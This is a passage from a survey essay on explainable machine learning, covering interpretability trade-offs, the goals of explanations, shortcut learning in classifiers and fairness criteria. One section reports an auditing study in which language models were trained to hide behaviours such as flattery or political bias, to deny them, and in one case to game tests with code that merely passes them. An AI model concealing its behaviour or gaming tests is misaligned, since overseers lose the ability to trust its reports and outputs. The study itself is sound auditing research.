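A linear model on raw pixels gives each position in the picture a fixed weight, so if a dog moves from the left of a photograph to the right, its pixels get different weights. Whether a dark pixel is part of an eye also depends on the pixels around it, so an additive model fails too, because it treats each pixel separately. Similarly, a weighted sum of word counts gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same score.

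For decades, engineers tried to solve such problems by constructing better input features by hand, for example from the frequencies in a sound recording. Neural networks that learn their own features then performed better. Crook and colleagues take this as evidence that some domains contain patterns that simple models can't use. People can recognise a dog but can't write down a rule for doing so in terms of pixels. There may also be too many useful features to construct one by one.

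Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she argues that developers can still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. For instance, they can make a network compare parts of an image with examples from its training data, which a doctor can then look at. However, the network still judges similarity with layers of learned weights that nobody can follow. For open-ended work with language, no inherently interpretable model performs nearly as well as the large networks.

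Data such as a hospital patient's measurements over time fall between tables and photographs. Lipton cites a study of such records in which linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step, only with heavily engineered inputs. He argues that using these inputs made the linear models lose *decomposability*, the property that every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Some engineered inputs are easy to understand, such as the ratio of debt to income, but relying on hundreds of complicated ones moves the complexity from the model into its inputs.

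### Explaining the black box afterwards

The choice between a simple model and a black box would matter less if post-hoc explanations were good enough. Rudin argues that they can't be perfectly faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. In her example, a simple model imitates a black box correctly in 90% of cases. Its explanations are wrong in the other 10%, and a person who receives one doesn't know whether theirs is wrong.

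This argument works best against explanations that imitate the whole model. A narrower statement, such as that one more year at the address would reverse N's refusal, can be exactly true without replacing the model. Crook and colleagues also point to methods that use a network's internals. Researchers have tested whether the heat maps these methods produce for images change with what the network has learned, and some methods passed and others failed. Passing shows that a heat map depends on the network, but the map may still omit inputs that matter. Crook and colleagues reply that an incomplete explanation is often enough to expose a fault.

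Some uses require seeing the whole model. A judge may want to adjust a risk score for facts it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge can see such an omission immediately in a list of three rules, but a statement about which change would lower one defendant's score might not reveal it.

### When the trade-off is real

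A developer has to trade accuracy for simplicity when the outcome depends on patterns that no small model can express and the data are plentiful and clean enough for a complex model to learn them. Images and text meet both conditions. Many tables of data about people may not, because chance strongly influences the outcomes.

Crook and colleagues propose treating the time available as a third factor alongside performance and explainability. A developer with a week may have to choose between an accurate black box and a mediocre simple model, but a year of work on the inputs might produce a simple model that is just as accurate. They add that a fair comparison would allow the same year for studying the black box. Rudin had already argued that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision.

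The trade-off also exists only if people can learn what they want to know from the simpler model. Haufe and colleagues call the usual trade-off misleading because even a linear model's weights may not reveal which inputs are related to the target, as suppressor variables show. But an auditor who only needs to know what the model computes does gain something in return for lower accuracy, as does a doctor who wants to correct one curve of an additive model.

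Where a simpler model does predict less well, neither accuracy nor simplicity should automatically take priority. If a hospital screens 100,000 patients, lowering the error rate by one percentage point means 1,000 fewer wrong results. Lipton warns against giving up such gains merely to win doctors' trust in the short term. But accuracy on test data doesn't guarantee accuracy in use. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google used a proprietary model that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models rated it as dangerous. Rudin notes that outsiders will never find out why. Whether a model is simple or complex, a small overall gain in accuracy can also hide a loss for one group of people.

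Rudin makes two proposals for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The stricter rule doesn't settle cases in which the black box is slightly better, but the reports would at least show how large the difference is on that task, which a benchmark average can't do.

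## The goals that explanations are meant to serve

People want different things from an explanation. A developer may want to know where the model fails, a scientist what causes a disease, and a rejected applicant whether the decision was right. An explanation that helps one of them may be useless to the others.

Researchers have drawn up many lists of the goals that explanations serve, and most of the entries fall under five: reliability, fairness, causality, transparency and justification. Most lists also include trust, but it is more a result of meeting other goals than a goal itself.

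### What the training objective leaves out

A lender trains its model to make few prediction errors. The lender also wants the model to avoid discrimination, comply with the law and keep working in a recession, but can't write all of this into the training objective. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that the need for explanations comes from such gaps, which they call *incompleteness*. Lipton makes much the same point about hiring algorithms, which should serve productivity, ethics and legality, although developers typically can't optimise ethics or legality directly.

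Developers can close part of the gap. If the lender worries about refusing women more often than men, it can train the model to minimise

prediction error + λ × difference in refusal rates between women and men

where λ determines how much the difference counts. Nobody needs an explanation of the model to calculate this. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that research on fairness and privacy has flourished with formal criteria and without interpretability. But a formula covers only the groups and the idea of fairness that someone thought of in advance. If the model puts recent immigrants at a disadvantage, neither term need reveal it.

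Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is. They can't do the same for a requirement that nobody wrote down. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which incompleteness arises:

- **Scientific understanding.** Nobody can fully specify what counts as knowledge, so scientists ask for explanations that they can turn into knowledge.
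- **Safety.** Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail.
- **Ethics.** People's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or a bias may be one that nobody expected.
- **Mismatched objectives.** A clinical system might optimise cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment.
- **Trade-offs.** Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict in ways that nobody fully understands beforehand.

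"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that not every system needs an explanation. It considers one unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if long study and use have shown that the system works. The paper's examples of systems that run without human intervention include postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

Some philosophers would extend this exemption to medicine. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes a debate in which one side considers explanations unnecessary if a system is reliable enough. On that side, Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system. London adds that preferring a clearer but less accurate system harms the patients whose diseases it misses.

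Buijsman replies that a person usually makes the final decision, so an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. This is a good reply for systems that advise people, but a weaker one for systems that act alone. Both sides also need a way to establish that a system is reliable. Tests can do this for the situations they cover, but the safety problem that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe concerns situations nobody thought to test.

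### The main lists of goals

Lipton collected five aims of explanation from the literature in 2016, and Doshi-Velez and Kim named a similar set a year later. *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018) gives four reasons to explain a model, which Vilone and Longo (2020) summarise in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* as justifying decisions, controlling the model by finding its flaws, improving its accuracy and efficiency, and discovering new knowledge.

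*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) reviews about 400 contributions and finds nine goals for explanations. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) starts from the people who use explanations. It distinguishes two long-term goals, understanding and trust, from seven shorter-term objectives and the tasks that serve them.

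The table sorts the entries of all five lists by goal. Some entries would fit in more than one row.

| Goal | Lipton | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Adadi and Berrada | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Transferability | Reliability, robustness | Control, improve | Transferability, confidence | Debug or improve a model |
| Fairness | Fair and ethical decisions | Fairness | Justify (in part) | Fairness | Detect discrimination (a task) |
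| Causality | Causality | Causality | Discover | Causality | Learn about a domain |
| Transparency | – | – | Control (in part) | Informativeness | Understanding |
| Justification | Fair and ethical decisions (in part) | – | Justify | – | Justify actions, contest decisions |
| Trust | Trust | Trust | – | Trustworthiness | Trust |
| Other | Informativeness | Privacy, usability | – | Accessibility, interactivity, privacy | Comply with standards, act on the output, understand data use |

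The lists differ more in wording than in aims. *Transferability*, for example, means that a model keeps working in conditions unlike those it was trained in, which is part of reliability. The same word can also refer to different aims. For Lipton, *informativeness* means giving a decision-maker useful information of any kind, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found that researchers mostly sought information about a model's inner relations.

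"Justify" is ambiguous too. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) interprets it as checking that a decision did not come from bias, which is a question of fairness. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) connects it to a person's right to an explanation. "Discover" is broader than causality, because a scientist can learn from a pattern without knowing what causes it.

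Researchers pursue some of the listed goals much more often than others. In the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, more than 100 papers aimed at informativeness, 14 at fairness, seven at causality and one at privacy.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, collected 29 goals from more than 100 publications, though they suspect that some are the same goal under different names. Many fit under the five goals above. For example, "debugability" and "verification" belong under reliability. Others don't fit as well. Usability depends on the whole system, including the screen and the user's routine, not just the model. Privacy can be a reason to give an explanation, since someone may want to know what personal information a model has stored, but also a reason to withhold one, since outsiders might use it to learn about the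 people in the training data.

### Five questions about a loan model

The five goals lead to different questions about the same loan model:

| Goal | Question | Who typically asks | What the answer concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Will the model still predict repayment in a recession, and for whom does it fail? | Developers, loan officers | The model, compared with the world |
| Fairness | Does the model put women or an ethnic minority at a disadvantage, perhaps through years at address? | Applicants, regulators | The model and its data, judged by a norm |
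| Causality | Does staying at one address make people more likely to repay? | Scientists, managers | The world |
| Transparency | Can a person follow how the model gets from the inputs to the score? | Auditors, regulators | The model |
| Justification | Is one missed payment a good enough reason to refuse this applicant? | The applicant, and the lender who has to answer | A norm, applied to one decision |

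Doshi-Velez and Kim call a model *reliable* if it reaches a certain level of performance even when its inputs or parameters vary, and *fair* if it does not discriminate against protected groups. They use *causality* to mean that if changing an input changes the prediction, making the same change in the real system has the predicted effect. Lipton uses *transparency* to mean an understanding of the model's mechanism. A *justification* gives reasons why a decision was right, which requires more than an accurate account of how it was made.

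People easily confuse questions about the model with questions about the world. In the thought experiment by Renftle and colleagues, Alice can ask how her filter distinguishes spam from other email, or what distinguishes spam from other email. Someone could answer the second question without looking at the filter. Similarly, one more year at the address would reverse the applicant's refusal under model N. That is a fact about N, and it would be true even if moving house had no effect on whether people repay.

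Norms are also a separate matter, because two people can agree on every weight in model L and still disagree about whether a lender should refuse someone a loan over a missed payment.

Transparency is unusual among the five goals because people often want it as a means to something else. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, separates the proximate aim of explaining aspects of a model from the ultimate aims behind it. Lipton also treats transparency as a property of models and doesn't list it as an aim. It still deserves separate treatment because an auditor who doesn't yet know what might be wrong may need to see the whole model.

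An explanation can also help someone find out whether a goal has been met without helping to meet it. Langer and colleagues call finding out the *epistemic* side of a goal and meeting it the *substantial* side. If a regulator learns from an explanation that a model penalises women, the model will still penalise them until someone changes it. For transparency, the two sides are nearly the same, since helping a person understand the model is already most of what that goal requires.

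The third column of the table lists only the people who typically ask for an explanation. Suresh and colleagues warn against tying goals to roles. For example, activists may want to test a model for errors, which people usually consider a developer's job, and a lawyer or judge may challenge a decision about someone else.

Different goals may also call for explanations of different scope. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that global explanations matter for detecting bias and for science, and local ones for justifying a single decision. In the loan example, applicants may learn from an explanation of their own refusal that years at address counted against them. But they can't learn from it whether this input lowers one ethnic group's scores more than another's, because that requires looking at many people. A global summary, however, may not describe what happened in one applicant's case.

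Doshi-Velez and Kim present this as a hypothesis for others to test. They also expect available time to matter, since a doctor at the bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days. But the division between global and local is not strict. A developer may discover a general fault from one strange prediction, and a person who contests a single refusal as discriminatory may need evidence about many other applicants.

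### The argument from explanation to trust

Trust is the most common goal in the review by Langer and colleagues. They cite 78 publications that connect it with explanations, but 67 of these did not investigate the connection empirically. Of the other 11, two found evidence that explanations help, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

Renftle and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning that many papers leave implicit. Applied to a lender and its applicants, it has four premises:

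1. The lender can explain the model's predictions if and only if the model is explainable to the lender.
2. The goal of the explanation is to create trust among the applicants.
3. The lender can create this trust if and only if the applicants accept the explanation as a justification for the decision.
4. If the applicants accept the explanation as a justification, it creates trust.

Renftle and colleagues object that an explainable model is not enough for trust, because none of the premises guarantees that applicants will accept the explanation. The lender may understand the model perfectly and still fail to convince anyone. An applicant can understand exactly how L counts a missed payment and still consider the rule unjust.

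An explainable model may not be necessary for trust either. People may trust a system because of its past performance or the reputation of those who promote it, which contradicts the "only if" in premise 3. The studies that Langer and colleagues found offer little support even for the weaker claim that explanations often increase trust.

"Trust" also has several meanings. Lipton points out that if it means only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust without any explanation. It could also mean feeling at ease with a model, or being willing to hand over control to it. Whether to hand over control depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If the model fails on cases that people get right, human supervision is still worthwhile.

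According to *Questioning the AI* (2020), which reports interviews with people who design AI products, product teams often worry that users trust a system too little and want explanations to increase adoption. But users benefit from trusting a system only as much as it deserves.

Buijsman cites experiments in which people trusted a system too little or too much. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Participants got 55.5% right on their own and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse and put in less effort than those whose system was 75% accurate.

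Even telling people how accurate a system is may have little effect. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. Explanations might bring trust closer to the level a system warrants, but Buijsman concedes that current ones typically fail to do so.

Trust is a poor target for explanations. If a doctor learns from an explanation that a model relies on something irrelevant and stops using the model, the explanation has worked, but a team that measures success by trust would count it as a failure. Suresh and colleagues keep trust as a long-term goal but don't expect any method to achieve it directly, and they add that trust may also grow through regulation and standards.

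### What researchers and practitioners aim for

Many researchers still don't define what their explanations should achieve. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three major machine learning conferences. Of these papers, 77% mainly proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability, and 11% included a study with human users. These percentages are approximate, because the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked.

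The lack of formal definitions is partly understandable if Doshi-Velez and Kim are right that people want explanations for goals they can't fully formalise. But Moshkovitz and colleagues ask researchers to specify at least what they are explaining and to whom, even if not mathematically. Counterfactual explanations are their example of a clear objective, since anyone can check whether a proposed change to the inputs would alter the output.

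They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods. Respondents could choose several goals for a recent project:

| Goal of the explanations | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding patterns in data | 58.8% | 20 |
| Enhancing trust | 58.8% | 20 |
| Debugging and improving a model | 52.9% | 18 |
| Complying with regulations | 8.8% | 3 |

With only 34 respondents, the difference between 20 and 18 is not meaningful. Even if the sample were random, a result of 58.8% would be compatible with a true share from about 42% to 74%. The sample was not random, and 24 of the respondents worked in academia, where few people have to satisfy a regulator. The published answers also have no category for fairness or for justifying decisions, so the survey can't show how common those goals are.

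Of the 34 respondents, 26 said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly, although 15 had not known how to check the explanations' quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. In their checklist for future papers, they give "helps trust" as an example of an overly vague claim, although enhancing trust was one of the two most common goals in their survey.

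## Reliability and explanations that reveal faults in a model

A model is reliable if its predictions stay correct when conditions change, for example in another hospital, in a recession, or once people start to act on its output. Explanations can help developers foresee failures by showing that a model depends on something that may not last, and they have exposed some serious faults this way. But in controlled tests, where researchers plant a fault, many methods work much better if the user already suspects what is wrong.

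### Good test results from a bad model

Developers usually split one set of examples at random into training and test data. As Lipton points out, test accuracy then measures performance on new cases from the same source. Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for 90% of its pneumonia patients and 10% of its other patients, and this scanner prints a small mark on every X-ray. A model that relies only on the mark is right in 90% of the test cases. In a hospital that uses the portable scanner for everyone, the same model predicts pneumonia for every patient.

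The mark is a *spurious correlation*, a feature that predicts the target in the available data but has no meaningful connection with it. Relying on such a feature is called *shortcut learning* or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes real cases much like the invented one. One network detected pneumonia from hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays, and others detected cancer from the staining patterns of particular laboratories.

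A shortcut can improve a model's test results. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to the "happy" recordings in a dataset of emotional speech, and the model's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Conditions can also change because people respond to the model. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming more able to repay. Users' confidence is no better a guide to reliability than test accuracy, since a doctor who has seen a model do well on familiar patients has no evidence of how it will do on unfamiliar ones.

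To judge a model's reliability, a developer needs to know which features the model depends on across many cases, or within groups of similar cases. The developer must then decide which of these features could stop being related to the target, and no explanation method can determine this. An unexpected feature may be harmless. For example, attributions often highlight inputs that only cancel noise, which is one reason Haufe and colleagues doubt that experts can use attributions to accept or reject a model.

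### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a system that learned readable rules had produced one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

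Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which was very effective. A hospital that sent them home because a model predicted they were at low risk would have put them in danger. More test data of the same kind would not have revealed this danger, because the patients with asthma in that data would have received intensive care too.

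The researchers could have repaired the neural network, for instance by removing the asthma input and retraining it. They decided against using the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women might also receive more aggressive care, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the asthma weight and set it to zero or make it positive.

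Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten extra terms for pairs of inputs on data from 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The plot for asthma again showed a lower risk, and an expert could delete or redraw that plot. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

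Editing the asthma plot does not fully solve the problem. Deleting it treats asthma as if it made no difference, although asthma patients are at much higher risk without hospital care. The data can't show how much higher, because most of these patients received that care. Wheezing is also among the model's 46 inputs and may reflect part of the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues warn that the plots, like linear weights, depend on the model's other inputs.

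The discovery also depended on medical knowledge. Everyone involved knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, so the plot looked wrong. They might not have noticed a similar fault in the plot for an obscure laboratory value.

### The source tag on horse pictures

An image classifier has no separate curve for each meaningful feature, so developers need a post-hoc method to see what it uses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). This method starts with the model's output and divides it among the units in the previous layer, roughly in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this step layer by layer until each pixel has a score, and these scores add up to the output. A heatmap shows the scores as colours.

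One study examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses very accurately in tests. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but those of the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag.

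Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the Fisher vector classifier's confidence in the label "horse", while the network's output hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". This experiment was necessary because, as Dembinsky and colleagues note, a person who sees a strange heatmap can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

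Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps carefully, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which groups similar heatmaps. It showed that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways, using the horse and rider, hurdles and other surroundings, the tag in portrait pictures, or the tag in landscape pictures. It also revealed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly from the plain blue padding that the developers had added at the edges to make the pictures square. People who inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand had missed this fault.

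### Sanity checks for heatmaps

A heatmap can look convincing even if it barely depends on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, though its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If a method's heatmaps stay the same in these tests, they can't reveal what the original network learned.

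The gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer to highlight the image regions that most affect a class score. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps barely changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

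The Integrated Gradients heatmap for a picture of a bird still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the positive and negative scores lost their correlation with the original ones almost immediately. A person judging by eye could have accepted a heatmap from a network that could no longer recognise birds.

Later work found problems with the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two unrelated noise patterns are very dissimilar. They also found that Guided Backpropagation was better than the gradient at identifying regions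 whose removal changed the network's output.

A method that ignores a model's weights still can't help with debugging, but the tests are a poor way to rank methods. In the survey of 34 people by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 13 relied on sanity checks, while 8 either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

### Faults that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later tested whether explanations help users find faults they don't already know about, the task that matters most for reliability. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class.

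To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% did so for any signal and class.

They then compared heatmaps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For faulty bone-age networks and X-rays with the tag, heatmaps from four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. But heatmaps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same map. The methods could therefore wrongly suggest that a normal network used the tag. None of them reliably showed when a network depended on the blurred background.

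If the developer has only X-rays without the tag, no heatmap can highlight the tag. The heatmaps of faulty and normal networks differed on such images, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. But a developer who doesn't suspect a fault has no normal copy of the network to compare with, and wouldn't know what the differences meant.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. Some knew about possible spurious signals and others did not. The table shows the median answers. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes, and influence functions identify the training images that most affected a prediction.

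| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV results rejected the faulty model. Explanations lowered the others' median answer from 4 to 3, a neutral answer that would not stop a hospital from using a faulty model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation on this task.

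### Recent tests with planted faults

An explanation that highlights parts of an image can miss an error caused by something absent from it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added a small patch to the training pictures of sheep. The model learned to rely on the patch and often classified sheep without it as cows. GradCAM highlighted the sheep in these pictures, which didn't reveal that the missing patch caused the error. Finding the cause required a method that traces the error back to regions of the training images.

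Methods that search for patterns across many explanations have done better. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tests one such method on five planted correlations, four of which the models learned as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four. For the other, it reported a "continuous sound" when the shortcut was wind. It raised no false alarms. This is a good result, but five correlations are too few to estimate how often the method would miss a fault.

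The largest tests concern language models, neural networks that generate text. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to it. Another language model then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

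The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts by chatting alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It examines only outputs, using a third model to write many different openings for texts, which the model under investigation then continues. Tools that read or alter a network's internal activity helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

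Part of the problem was that the investigator used the evidence poorly. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can label, found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model used here, might have done better.

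Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts to explain some code. Two parameters in the code were named "max" and "min" but didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. When the parameters had neutral names, Gemma made the error once in 30 attempts.

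Karvonen and colleagues asked a strong language model to predict which edits to a prompt would change such behaviours. Three tools that read internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve on the predictions it made from the conversation alone. This held for predictors from three companies. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Running the edited prompts showed directly whether it did, and a full investigation cost only one or two dollars.

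### Rejecting a wrong prediction

Doctors and loan officers, unlike developers, have to decide whether to follow a particular prediction. An explanation helps if it leads them to follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, which researchers call *appropriate reliance*. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully.

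*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) experimentally tested plain-language explanations of an AI system's advice, which drew on several types of data. Participants saw either one combined recommendation or a separate one for each type. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and by 3.8 points with separate advice.

Such a gain can occur without people getting better at recognising wrong advice. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and people follow its advice in 70% of cases, whether it is right or wrong. They respond appropriately in 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of cases. If explanations persuade them to follow 75% of the advice, right or wrong, the figure rises to 65%, even though they reject 25% of the wrong advice instead of 30%.

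The experiment found no measurable drop in how often people rejected wrong advice when they were given explanations. If explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice, their effect on whether people followed the advice should differ between the two, but the experiment found no significant difference. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

People may also agree with a system because they would have reached the same answer alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) therefore favours measuring reliance by comparing people's decisions on the same case with and without AI support. It also cites evidence that explanations help people check a system's answers only if they engage with the explanations enough, and a busy doctor may not have time for that.

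### Testing, uncertainty estimates and monitoring

Developers can look for shortcuts without any explanation if they have a list of suspects. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers by looking at examples in which a suspicious cue points to the wrong label. It compares two rates:

- how often the model predicts the cue's usual label when the cue is present but that label is wrong
- how often it predicts that label when the cue is absent

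If the first rate is significantly higher, the method edits the texts to check whether the cue causes the predictions. A developer could test the horse classifier similarly by counting how often it labels tagged pictures of other things as "horse". If the dataset has no such pictures, the developer can make some, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari. This test is more direct than a heatmap, but someone must first think of testing the tag, and a heatmap can suggest it.

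Developers can also train against known shortcuts. Group DRO divides the training data into groups, such as horses with and without a tag, and minimises the error in whichever group currently has the highest error. Delzer and Bender found that methods that use explanations to correct image classifiers generally did better than Group DRO and another standard method. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. It generates slightly altered images that would change the model's decision and adds them to the training data.

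The comparison also shows that a model can be hard to repair when its shortcut almost always predicts the right label. Most of the methods need to know which group each image belongs to. SpRAy can estimate this automatically, but it worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. The validation data also contained very few images that broke the spurious pattern, so developers could not reliably use it to choose the version of the model that had unlearned the shortcut.

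Uncertainty estimates let a model pass difficult cases to a person, but they don't necessarily reveal shortcuts. The hospital model that relies on the scanner's mark would be confident about every marked X-ray, because the mark was a good predictor in its training data. Similarly, asthma patients had a clearly low risk in the pneumonia data, so uncertainty estimates wouldn't necessarily flag that pattern.

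Monitoring compares a model's predictions with what happens after people start using it, and can catch faults that nobody thought to test for. Changes in the inputs, such as a sudden fall in applicants' incomes, can be detected quickly. Errors take longer to detect, and some are never found. For example, a lender can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Monitoring a pneumonia model could have revealed the problem with asthma only after patients sent home had become seriously ill or died.

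## Fairness and explanations that look for discrimination

A lender can discriminate in its treatment of applicants, if protected attributes such as sex or ethnicity drive its decisions, or in its outcomes, if approval rates or error rates differ substantially across groups. A model can be fair in one of these senses and unfair in the other.

Feature attributions describe the inputs a model uses, not how many people in each group it refuses, so they are at most evidence about treatment. They can mislead even about treatment, because a neutral-looking input can stand in for a protected attribute.

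### Treatment and outcomes

The simplest definition of fair treatment is *fairness through unawareness*, which requires only that a model doesn't use protected attributes explicitly. *Individual fairness* requires a model to treat similar people similarly, so someone has to decide who counts as similar. The common definitions of fair outcomes compare groups:

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups |
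|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of applicants the lender approves |
| Equal opportunity | The share it approves among those who would repay |
| Equalized odds | The same share, and also the share it approves among those who would not repay |
| Equal predictive value | The share who repay among those it approves |

These criteria can conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would repay. A model that makes no mistakes approves exactly those people and meets the last three criteria, but not statistical parity. The women's approval rate is 75% of the men's, so the model would also fail the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule" if that hiring rule applied to loans. To approve 70 people from each group, the lender would have to refuse ten men who would repay and accept ten women who would not.

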